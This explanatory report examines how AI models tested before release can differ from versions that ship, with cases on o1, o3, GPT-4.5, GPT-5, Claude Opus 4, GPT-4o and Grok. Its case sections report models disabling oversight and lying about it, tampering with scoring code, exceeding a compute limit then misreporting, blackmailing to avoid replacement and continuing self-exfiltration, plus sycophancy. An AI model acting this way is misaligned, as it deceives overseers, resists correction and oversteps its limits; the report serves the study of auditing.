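# Auditing an AI model before release when a different version ships

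## What a model version is, and where it can change between test and use

Pre-release auditing means testing an AI model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before the public can use it. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but several also give access to outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's testing and safeguards that accompanies its release.

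A system card often describes a model closely related to the one now on offer, though readers will naturally assume the two are the same. The developer may have trained the model further after testing ended, and may change it again months after launch without changing its name. How far a test result still applies depends on which parts of the model version changed.

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a piece of text. Training adjusts the weights, and from time to time the developer saves a copy, called a snapshot (many developers call it a checkpoint). The shipped version is the model that users or customers receive on a given date.

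### From the first training run to later updates

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which writes fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then teaches the model most of how to behave like one, including what to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users like, and their relative weighting shapes the final model's behaviour. A developer can therefore change how a model behaves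 by adjusting the weighting late in the process, without changing the base model.

Post-training produces a series of snapshots, and the developer picks one as the release candidate. At OpenAI in 2025, a candidate for ChatGPT went through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the candidate while everyone else kept the existing model. During such a test, two people who select the same model name at the same time can be using different snapshots.

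Outside evaluators usually test a model before it is final, as external red teamers did with OpenAI's o1. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes two snapshots, a "near-final" one and the one released on 5 December 2024. The red teamers, outside specialists who try to provoke harmful output, tested the near-final snapshot, and OpenAI used the same snapshot for its own tests for severe risks. It ran its more routine safety evaluations on the release snapshot. Between the two, OpenAI did more post-training to make the model better at following formats and instructions, and it judged that the earlier results for severe risks still applied. OpenAI described the model that the US and UK government institutes tested only as "a version of the o1 model".

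OpenAI changed the model again on 17 December, twelve days after the card came out, when it launched an improved o1. It stated in a footnote that the card did not cover this version. OpenAI did not add the passage explaining which snapshot went through which test until 19 December.

Outside evaluators usually test a model between the time a nearly finished snapshot exists and launch, while the developer keeps improving the model. This may be changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, about assessments during training, though it had named no partner and set no terms of access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. OpenAI's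 employees already use the model for practical work during internal deployment, so a model tested before launch may already be in use. Earlier access gives testers more time, but unless they test again later, it also puts more training between the snapshot they test and the one that ships.

A model can also keep changing after launch. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, each with new post-training. OpenAI said it used external red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and published system cards for big launches. An ordinary update could go out with neither, as happened in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A later update did get its own safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers an update to two models that kept their names, and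 has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception of users.

### What can change while the name stays the same

A model's answers depend on its served configuration, which is the weights together with the system prompt, filters, routing and inference settings in use when it answers a request. A developer can change any of these separately, and most of them without training.

The most obvious change is new weights, where the company replaces one snapshot with another under the same name, as with GPT-4o. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the weights have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log for ChatGPT, lists updates to GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant in the first half of 2026. Several entries describe an effect, such as fewer teaser-style phrases or better pacing, without specifying which component OpenAI changed.

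The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. The developer can rewrite it in minutes. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its consumer site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An auditor who tests the same weights without those instructions through the API (the interface that other software uses to call the model) may well find more violations than a visitor to the site would encounter.

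Filters are separate programs, usually small classifiers, that inspect a request or an answer and can block it. A developer can tighten or loosen them without changing the model. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with more permissive safeguards in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An auditor therefore can't tell from names alone whether two releases share the same weights.

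Routing determines which model answers a request. ChatGPT's router had been sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to OpenAI's slower reasoning models, but in October 2025 OpenAI redirected such conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant. This changed which model handled the conversations that would matter most to an auditor of mental-health safeguards. Routing can also complicate a test while it is running. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that Anthropic's coding tool sent flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and noted the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the mixture a customer would get, which would produce a different score.

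Inference settings control how the computer runs the weights. They include the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is, and the time a reasoning model may spend thinking. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, also shortened "Extended", the longest of the three. It restored "Extended" on 4 February.

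A model version also includes its numerical precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight or intermediate result. Lower precision saves memory and money but requires more rounding. When two next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

The model name in a request may reveal some of this or none of it. An alias is a model name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for instance, a request for `gpt-5.6` goes to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is the fixed name of a single snapshot. The two names have the same format, so a reader can't tell from them which one is an alias.

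Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name. But on the same page it reserves the right to change the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that this can cause minor differences in behaviour. A fixed name therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole served system stays the same.

### What an audit finding claims

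A behaviour specification is a developer's published document on how its models should behave. The main examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A specification ranks whose instructions the model should follow, lists things the model should never do, and describes the tone and honesty that users can expect. OpenAI calls its document an outline of intended behaviour, which commits the company to an aim and, implicitly, to a serious effort to reach it. It does not guarantee that no conversation will ever go wrong, and specifications of this kind normally give no tolerated rate of failure. To judge whether a violation means the developer has broken its commitment, an auditor needs a standard, which the auditor should state in advance.

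The document changes as well. OpenAI announced new editions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. The October edition added a section discouraging language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An auditor assessing a warm, clinging reply to a lonely user could have cited that section, but might have found no passage in the September edition that directly covered the same reply.

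A complete finding therefore includes the one served configuration tested, the date, the clause violated and the edition of the specification it comes from, how many conversations out of the total contained a violation, and what kind of conversations they were. If any of these is missing, readers will make their own assumption, usually that the finding describes the product they have in front of them.

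In an invented example, a company's specification forbids its chatbot to deny being an AI when a user sincerely asks. An auditor runs 1,000 test conversations with snapshot A and finds 2 violations, a rate of 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval for A's true rate on conversations of this kind is about 0.02% to 0.72%. The company then trains the model for two more weeks and ships the result, snapshot B.

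The auditor now knows that B descends from A, plus whatever the company chooses to disclose about the extra training, but she has not observed B in any conversation. Her figures alone are compatible with any violation rate for B, from zero to 100%. Most people would still assume that B resembles A, and they would often be right, but somebody has to state and defend the premise: on conversations like these, B's violation rate exceeds A's by no more than some margin *d*, or *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> + *d*. The auditor needs a value for *d* to put a figure on B's rate. If A's rate is at most 0.72% and *d* is 0.1 percentage points, B's rate is at most 0.82%.

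The company might defend the premise by showing that B is A, served in the same way, in which case *d* is zero. Alternatively, someone might run both snapshots on the same conversations and compare the results, but differences in rare violations are hard to detect. Suppose B's true rate were 0.6%, three times A's rate of 0.2%. A comparison using 1,000 conversations per snapshot would miss the difference more often than not, at the usual 5% significance level. Over a million such conversations, B would produce 6,000 false denials and A would produce 2,000.

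Or the company might argue from the kind of training it added, as OpenAI did for o1 when it called the late changes incremental. This is the weakest support of the three, because the company infers the model's behaviour from a description of the training. For example, training meant to improve instruction-following could also make the chatbot more likely to obey a business customer who tells it to pose as a human employee, which is the behaviour the auditor was testing for.

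### Three separate questions

People who ask whether an audit "still holds" after a change tend to treat three questions as one, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

An auditor who says that the released model is the same as the tested one has to specify whether that means the same weights or the same served configuration as a whole. Test conversations can reveal a difference, but they cannot prove that the two are identical. An auditor who wants proof needs either records from the developer or attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software or weights ran on a machine.

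Auditors can test whether two versions behave the same by comparing their answers, but the result holds only for the kinds of conversation in the test. Behaviour can differ even with identical weights if the filters or the thinking time have changed. A change in weights also doesn't show that behaviour differs on the point the audit was about. If the entire served configuration is identical, any remaining variation comes from chance and from differences between the conversations.

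To judge whether a model still meets the commitment, the auditor needs a stated edition of the specification and a standard for how many violations are too many. A model's behaviour can change without breaking the specification, as when a developer trims some catchphrases, and an unchanged model can fall out of compliance when the developer publishes a stricter edition. In the invented example, if the company had proved B identical to A, A's rate of 2 violations in 1,000 would have carried over to B, and the auditor would still have had to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

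## Cases where outside testers had an early version or little time

Most public information about which snapshot outside evaluators tested comes from the developers' system cards, though evaluators, journalists and a few readers have added details. In most of the cases below, the developer kept training the model after the evaluators tested it. OpenAI's o1 probably became more capable in that time, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 4 became much better behaved.

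### OpenAI o1

Before releasing o1 on 5 December 2024, OpenAI gave outside red teamers various snapshots of the model over about two months. METR and Apollo Research ran their own tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do when they work alone on long tasks, had what OpenAI called "an earlier checkpoint". OpenAI did not say how long either organisation had for testing.

METR ran o1 as an agent, using a surrounding program, called scaffolding, that let the model use tools and work through a task step by step. With basic scaffolding, o1 did worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffolding, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR thought o1 might be able to do better. It estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had used a tool wrongly. It also didn't know which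 tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

Apollo looked for scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. It told o1 to strongly pursue a particular goal, then let the model find evidence that its developers wanted something else. In one scenario, o1 tried 5% of the time to switch off what it took to be an oversight mechanism. In another, it secretly altered data to serve its own goal 19% of the time, or 6% without the strong instruction. When Apollo questioned o1 afterwards, the model denied what it had done or made up an explanation 99% of the time. Apollo still thought a catastrophe was unlikely, because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent.

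The list showing that red teamers such as Apollo had tested the near-final snapshot did not appear until two weeks after launch. The original card contained a general warning that figures for the production model "may vary slightly". OpenAI also mentioned that METR had tested an earlier snapshot, and it described the model in its own tests for severe risks as "near-final". It did not specify which version had produced the other results.

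During those two weeks, Zvi Mowshowitz tried to work out the answer from outside OpenAI in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). Readers had noticed that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on several of OpenAI's own tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that some of these tests had not used the release version, and that the tests for severe risks had used an earlier snapshot that was worse at following instructions. He added that those tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. Mowshowitz replied that certifying a model as safe requires establishing an upper limit on its abilities, and that OpenAI had tested a weaker version than the one it shipped. On 11 December he asked the company which results applied to the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

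Because the list was missing, Mowshowitz also matched two sets of results to the wrong version, despite spending hours on the card. He assumed that the refusal and jailbreak tests came from an old snapshot, but OpenAI later listed them as tests of the release version. He also thought METR had probably tested the finished o1, and called its results "rather scary". METR corrected him, saying that it too had tested an earlier snapshot.

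OpenAI argued that its severe-risk results also applied to the shipped version because the base model was the same and the late training was incremental. Its hacking tests, in which the model has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system, give some reason to doubt that argument. With 12 attempts at each task, the near-final o1 solved 46% of the high-school-level tasks, 13% of the college-level tasks and 13% of the professional ones, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which the late training improved in o1. The shipped version may therefore have been better at hacking than the version OpenAI tested. It would probably still have been rated "low" for cybersecurity risk, since OpenAI had given o1-preview that rating too, but a similar improvement could have pushed a model closer to a threshold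 over it.

OpenAI's card doesn't attribute any results to outside tests of the shipped version. The US and UK government institutes may have had the release snapshot, but OpenAI left their findings out of the card.

### GPT-4.5

METR received an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that METR had seven days of access and describes its work as quick experiments. METR had no time to build scaffolding for the new model, so it used scaffolding optimised for o1. It estimated GPT-4.5's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, at around 30 minutes.

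OpenAI also shared internal results with METR and helped it interpret them. METR's own measurements were consistent with these results, placing GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. Checking a developer's results is a sensible use of a short test, because an evaluator can judge whether they look plausible even if a week is too short to run everything. METR called this a promising direction. However, the evaluator still depends on what the developer chooses to share, and OpenAI shared only some of its results.

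OpenAI itself tested the shipped version for severe risks by running a final automated sweep on the launched model, an improvement on its testing of o1. But it did not commission new human red teaming for GPT-4.5. Instead, it reused difficult prompts from earlier red teaming of o3-mini and of deep research, its research agent. GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to 51% of the o3-mini prompts and 46% of the deep research prompts. Reusing prompts makes it easy to compare models, but the testers did not write these to find weaknesses specific to GPT-4.5.

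Apollo also tested GPT-4.5 and found more scheming than in GPT-4o and less than in o1. OpenAI did not say which snapshot Apollo had, but it did warn that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety if they test a model's capabilities after training has ended. It listed three remedies that more days with the finished model would not have provided: tests during development, tests for whether a model is deliberately hiding its abilities, and some allowance for abilities the evaluators had failed to elicit.

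### OpenAI o3 and the dispute over testing time

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut back its safety testing. In the report, summarised in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had "just days" to assess recent models. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

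The *Financial Times* also quoted a former technical employee who called it bad practice to test snapshots that OpenAI would later change. OpenAI replied that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, defended the pace of testing as a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said testing now took less time because of automation.

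A few days later the company published its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which supports parts of both accounts. METR had spent 15 days on earlier snapshots of the two models. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives three weeks, which is the same period if OpenAI counted working days. Either way, METR had more than "just days", though the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* may have been describing other testers. OpenAI also said it had given outside assessors both early snapshots and the final launch candidates, so some outsiders could test something very close to the shipped version.

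It is hard to tell which results came from which version. OpenAI said that METR's results came from earlier snapshots, but did not say which version produced the findings of Apollo or of Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested the models' hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute worked with an early version of the safeguards, so even an evaluator with the final weights could have been testing a different system from the one users got. In a comparison of how models handled images, red teamers used several snapshots of o3 over the test period, and OpenAI combined the ratings, which would hide any change in safety between the first snapshot and the last.

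METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than it expected from earlier trends. It also found the model cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one task, which involved making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In one of these, it replaced the functions that measured time so that slow code appeared to finish almost instantly. With only 24 runs, the true rate on that task could plausibly be between 7% and 42%. An auditor would need many more runs to tell whether the shipped version cheated more or less often than the snapshot. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that testing capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

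Apollo's examples of deception were closer to ordinary work. In one, the model had 100 credits of computing time for an urgent job and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about it, claimed to have stayed within the original limit. Apollo found less scheming overall than in o1 and thought catastrophic harm unlikely.

No published test compares METR's snapshots with the o3 that OpenAI shipped, so outsiders can't check whether the two were nearly identical. The closest thing to a comparison involves a much older version, a preview of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024. ARC Prize is a non-profit that maintains a set of puzzles for testing reasoning. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that the preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the competition's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much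 computing. When OpenAI released o3 in April, ARC Prize added a note that the company had confirmed the released model was a different version from the one tested.

ARC Prize then ran the released model on the same puzzles and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned 93 of 100 answers. ARC Prize marked the missing seven wrong, but the score would have been only 60% if all seven had been right. At the high setting, the model returned too few answers for ARC Prize to score it.

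Several things changed between the two tests, so the scores don't show how much of the large drop came from the weights. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and for use in products, and that users would get less computing per question than the preview had used. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI had not directly trained the released model on it. "Low" also meant different amounts of computing in the two tests.

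OpenAI had implied that o3 could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reported that Epoch AI, the research institute that created the problems, measured about 10% in its own test. OpenAI attributed the difference to having tuned o3 for speed.

These scores show that OpenAI used the name "o3" for two quite different models within four months, but they do not refute its reply to the *Financial Times*, which concerned the snapshots used in safety testing shortly before launch. Meta caused similar confusion the same month with Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised a high place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but the votes were for an experimental chat version that Meta had not released. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

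### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, and Apollo advised against using the model at all. Anthropic published the findings in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did not say how long the test lasted.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice, but it judged the rate of scheming high enough to advise against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

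Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and attributed most of it to a more general fault, which was that early snapshots would follow almost any instruction in a system prompt. In simulated settings they helped plan terrorist attacks and tried to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt with an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and so would have triggered this fault. Anthropic also noted that some scenarios looked artificial, with company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", which made the absolute rates hard to interpret. But Anthropic called the increase in these rates over its previous model "highly concerning".

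While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts out of training. It put the dataset back but did not think the omission was the whole cause, and the problem largely disappeared only after several other changes to training. In one of its own tests, Anthropic told the model to act as the software behind a medical advice app that sold sham treatments. Early snapshots almost always complied, whereas the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

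Anthropic's own staff checked the fix. The company said it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, based mainly on an automated audit in which one AI system plays the user and tries out many situations on another. The audit produced 414 transcripts of the final snapshot, and Anthropic's staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several snapshots.

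This is reasonable evidence that the model had changed a great deal, and the sham-treatment test supports this. It is weaker evidence that Apollo would have withdrawn its advice, because Anthropic used different scenarios and graded its own work. Other results in the card also suggest caution. In one test, the model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and Anthropic left it no way to influence the outcome except blackmail. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as sharing its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found that once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's control, it would usually continue. Anthropic had added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. Repeating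 Apollo's tests on the final snapshot would have been the most direct way to find out how much had changed.

Anthropic handled variation between snapshots more carefully when testing for dangerous capabilities. It ran the same tests on several snapshots and on the final release candidates. Some snapshots did better on biology and chemistry, others on hacking or working independently. Anthropic put every snapshot's scores into one report, which its leadership used to decide how strict the safeguards should be. Leadership could therefore see a high score from one snapshot even if another scored low. OpenAI would have had better evidence about o1's risks if it had also included the release snapshot in its severe-risk tests.

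The method works because a capability that appears in one snapshot may well reappear in the next. It would be less useful for judging behaviour. The highest rate of deception in any snapshot of Claude Opus 4 would have been the rate before Anthropic fixed the fault. That rate would overstate how often users encounter deception, so an auditor studying behaviour needs figures for the shipped model.

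### Evaluations with better access

METR reports that it got access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, about four times as long as it had with GPT-4.5. METR asked whether the model could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, and whether modest further development could make it dangerous in that way. The second question makes the conclusion more likely to hold if the developer continues training, because it allows for a somewhat stronger model.

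OpenAI also gave METR information that it could not have got from testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the text that the model writes for itself before it answers. The review found many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Apollo had no such access when it tested o1 and had to ask the model for short summaries of its own thinking. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The reliability of those answers depends on OpenAI's honesty and care, but a developer takes more of a risk by answering specific questions in writing than by merely calling its late changes incremental.

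METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had a narrow purpose and did not cover the model's alignment, persuasiveness or potential for misuse. The report contained little about whether GPT-5 followed OpenAI's Model Spec, although the evaluation was one of the more thorough outside ones at the time.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR had access to the final snapshot, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. Testing the final snapshot removes most of the doubt about the effects of late training. The version without safeguards helps evaluators estimate the most the model can do, because refusals no longer lower its scores. OpenAI reviewed METR's post about the work before it was published.

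### How the cases compare

Six of the cases have enough published detail to set side by side.

| Model | Who tested which version | Time | Main finding | What is known of the shipped version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | METR, an earlier snapshot; Apollo, the near-final one | Not stated | Matched people given two hours per task; schemed in some scenarios | OpenAI ran routine safety tests on it, but not its severe-risk tests |
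| GPT-4.5 | METR, an earlier snapshot | 7 days | Time horizon of about 30 minutes | OpenAI ran a final automated sweep |
| o3 | METR, earlier snapshots | 15 days | Time horizon of about 90 minutes; cheated in about 1% of attempts | Outside assessors also received the launch candidate |
| o3 on reasoning puzzles | ARC Prize, the preview of December 2024 | Not stated | 76% or 88%, depending on computing | ARC Prize measured 41% and 53%, with different amounts of computing |
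| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo, an early snapshot | Not stated | Advised against deployment | Anthropic checked its own fix and had no results from Apollo's tests |
| GPT-5 | METR, before release | Access from four weeks before launch | Probably not hiding its abilities; cheated in many cases | METR had allowed for modest further development |

Six cases are too few to show how common the problem is, and they are not a fair sample. Developers choose whom to invite, and if they invite nobody, there is no outside report. They also choose how much to publish. OpenAI drew criticism over o1 partly because the system card was detailed enough for readers to notice something odd. If it had said only that outside experts had tested the model, critics would have had much less to work with. Anthropic likewise chose to publish advice against deploying its own model. So the developers with the most embarrassing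 mismatches on record may well be the more open ones.

The cases are even less informative about how much late training usually changes. Measuring that requires running the same test on both versions under the same conditions. ARC Prize used the same puzzles but couldn't match the computing power. Anthropic's sham-treatment test is closer to what an auditor would want, but Anthropic described the results only in words. Neither provides a figure an auditor could use as the margin *d* for another model.

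## Cases where behaviour changed after release

An auditor could test the exact version that ships and still have an out-of-date result a month later. Some changes after launch are silent updates, which the provider makes without telling users or auditors. Others are safety patches, which correct harmful behaviour.

### The flattering GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 when an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

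The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding those clicks probably made agreeable answers more common. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no results showing how much each change contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

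OpenAI's one warning before launch came from its expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. It also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

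On Friday 25 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT throughout that week could have encountered the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a changed system prompt, all under the same name.

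The problem may have started before 24 April. Fortune quoted Altman saying that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, but OpenAI's fuller account covers only the latest update. If Altman was right, the version OpenAI restored may also have been somewhat too flattering.

Outside evaluators could have seen very little of this before launch. OpenAI ran the automated evaluations itself, its own staff did the hands-on testing, and a routine update like this one got neither external red teaming nor a system card. Some users received the candidate in the A/B test, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any outside evaluator among them. OpenAI says that it did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. Altman did post about the update, but an auditor could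 not have learned from his post that OpenAI had added a new reward signal.

After launch, outsiders could test the model against the published Model Spec, but tests through the API might have missed the fault because ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out this difference. He had also written about the change to the system prompt before OpenAI described it.

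An audit of the May 2024 version would not have detected the flattery in the April version, because the training that caused it had not happened yet. An audit of the April candidate probably would have, if it had included even a basic test for flattery. Users noticed the problem without any special method, and OpenAI acted on it within three days.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can try to check whether it keeps these promises.

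### Grok's altered instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok as an account on the social network X, where it replies to users' posts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

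In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that on 14 May Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. Users were the first to notice, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change.

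The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates xAI's explanation to 16 May, two days after somebody altered Grok's prompt. In the statement, which IT-Online quotes, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also planned a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

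xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how. Grok produced an explanation of its own, that its prompt told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. As *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out, a language model is not a reliable source on such matters, because it may invent an answer. An auditor can't establish what a system prompt contains by asking the model.

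On 8 July, eight weeks after the May incident, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had announced a significant improvement to the chatbot a few days earlier. A researcher interviewed for Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thought the recent changes had made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic content. xAI published its own explanation late that Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

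*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) reproduces xAI's statement about the incident. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the Grok account was active for 16 hours, and that outdated code in the update made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading on X, including extremist ones. It also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, an auditor could have tested the same weights through another route during those hours and found nothing wrong.

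The promise to publish prompts had some effect. Later in July, xAI found that Grok 4, its newest model, would search for Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought. xAI published a prompt change on GitHub that told the model to rely on its own analysis (Willison, 2025). Outsiders could read the new instruction and test whether it worked. But a published prompt doesn't prove that X is using it, and xAI had not promised to publish the upstream code that it blamed for the July incident.

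Testing Grok's launch version could not have predicted an edit that an employee made later. But an audit could have given a more general warning by measuring how readily the model followed extreme instructions. Anthropic found that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 followed such instructions too readily. After February, an auditor with access to xAI's procedures could also have asked who could change the prompt without a second person's approval, which would probably have been more useful than running many more test conversations.

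### Faults in serving Claude

Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, although Anthropic had not retrained the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software that serves the models.

The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers increased the share that was misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

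The second bug came from a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally caused the models to give a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai in the answer. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug affected how Claude chose each word. Claude's software calculates a probability for every possible next word, discards the least likely ones and draws at random from the rest. Some of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and some at 32-bit, so different parts of the program could rank different words as most probable, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause.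 But the workaround had also been hiding another bug, which made a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

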